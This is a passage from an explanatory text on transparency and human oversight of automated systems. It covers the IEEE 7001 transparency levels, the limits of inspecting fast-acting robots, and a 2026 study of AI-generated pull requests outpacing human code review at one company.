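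Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In their last experiment, a note told participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants first wrote down their own estimates. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had before.

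The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so trained operators might notice more. The remedy also requires knowing in advance what is unusual. The researchers could write the note because they had chosen the odd apartments themselves.

Knowing when a system has failed may help people calibrate their trust in it more than seeing how it works. Theodorou and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which people received extra feedback about a system's failures. They knew the system was not completely reliable, and they became better at judging when to depend on it.

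### IEEE 7001 and its five groups

Because people need different things from the same machine, a single measure of transparency would not be much use. The engineering association IEEE therefore developed a standard with a separate scale for each group. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor who worked on it, set out the plan in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). For the delivery robot, the groups' needs might look like this:

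| Group | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A simple account of what the robot is doing and why | A button that answers "why did you stop?" |
| Safety certifiers | Technical details and verified test results | The model, the specification and the search results |
| Accident investigators | A trace of what led to the accident | Sensor readings and commands from the last minute |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Evidence they can explain in court | The investigators' findings, with the records behind them |
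| Wider society | An accessible description of the technology | A short film about how the robot works |

Certifiers work before an accident and have to consider every run the robot could produce. Investigators need the details of one run, including what the sensors reported, which no proof can provide. Winfield compared the equipment for recording those details to an aircraft's flight recorder and argued that operating an autonomous system without it should be illegal. The recorder's log would overwhelm a patient, who needs a one-sentence answer, but that answer would give an investigator almost no evidence.

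IEEE published the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in 2022. It has separate scales for different groups, each running from 0, for no transparency, to 5, so a robot can score high for investigators and 0 for users. On the scale for users, written instructions are enough for level 1. At level 3, users must be able to ask for an explanation of what the system has just done, and at level 4, they must be able to ask what it would do in a given situation.

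The levels make a vague demand for transparency testable, and a buyer can write them into a contract. But they measure the information a machine provides rather than how much people learn from it. Wortham and colleagues' display continuously gave observers accurate information, and many still misunderstood the robot.

### Depending on a system that is open to inspection

Even users who understand a system may not have time to use what they know. A robot that uses the action-selection method Theodorou and colleagues describe may consult parts of its plan thousands of times a minute. At 1,000 a minute, someone reading one entry per second would need about 17 minutes to review each minute of operation. A display can show just the main decisions, but then the user depends on whoever chose what to leave out. A spoken sentence takes about three seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 metres per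 second travels 6 metres. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest shorter explanations in emergencies, because reading a long one could use up the time people need to prevent harm. At such speeds, the user relies on a brake or a runtime monitor and learns the reasons later, as Wiener feared.

A large volume of material can have the same effect even when nothing is moving. Programmers can read every line of their company's code, and many companies require a colleague to review each proposed change, or *pull request*, before it becomes part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to this check at a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January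 2024 to April 2026.

By the tenth month, the company was close to its goal and labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as created by AI, up from almost none before the announcement. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Reviewers had the same access to the code as before but less time for each change.

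The study found no sign that quality suffered. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have worked well, in which case relying on them was reasonable, or some faults may not have come to light by April 2026. A reviewer who approved code without commenting may also have read it. He and colleagues studied one company, which paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and they regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

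People who stop checking may gradually lose the ability to check. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that the skill of judging AI-written code is concentrated among experienced developers, and that long reliance on AI can erode it. Their own study did not measure skill, but programmers also learn how a system works by reviewing its code, and approving a change without comment probably teaches them less than discussing it. A company could keep full access to its code while fewer and fewer of its employees could use that access.

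Frequent updates make users' understanding go out of date. During the study, Anthropic released three new versions of its model Claude, and the company's usage logs did not record which version a developer was using. A developer who had learned what mistakes one version tended to make could not assume that the next would make the same ones. The delivery robot's users would have this problem too. If an update made the robot call for help at the second-lowest battery level as well, the engineers could repeat their search, but a customer who had learned the old rule would find out it had changed when the robot called for help for no reason she could see.
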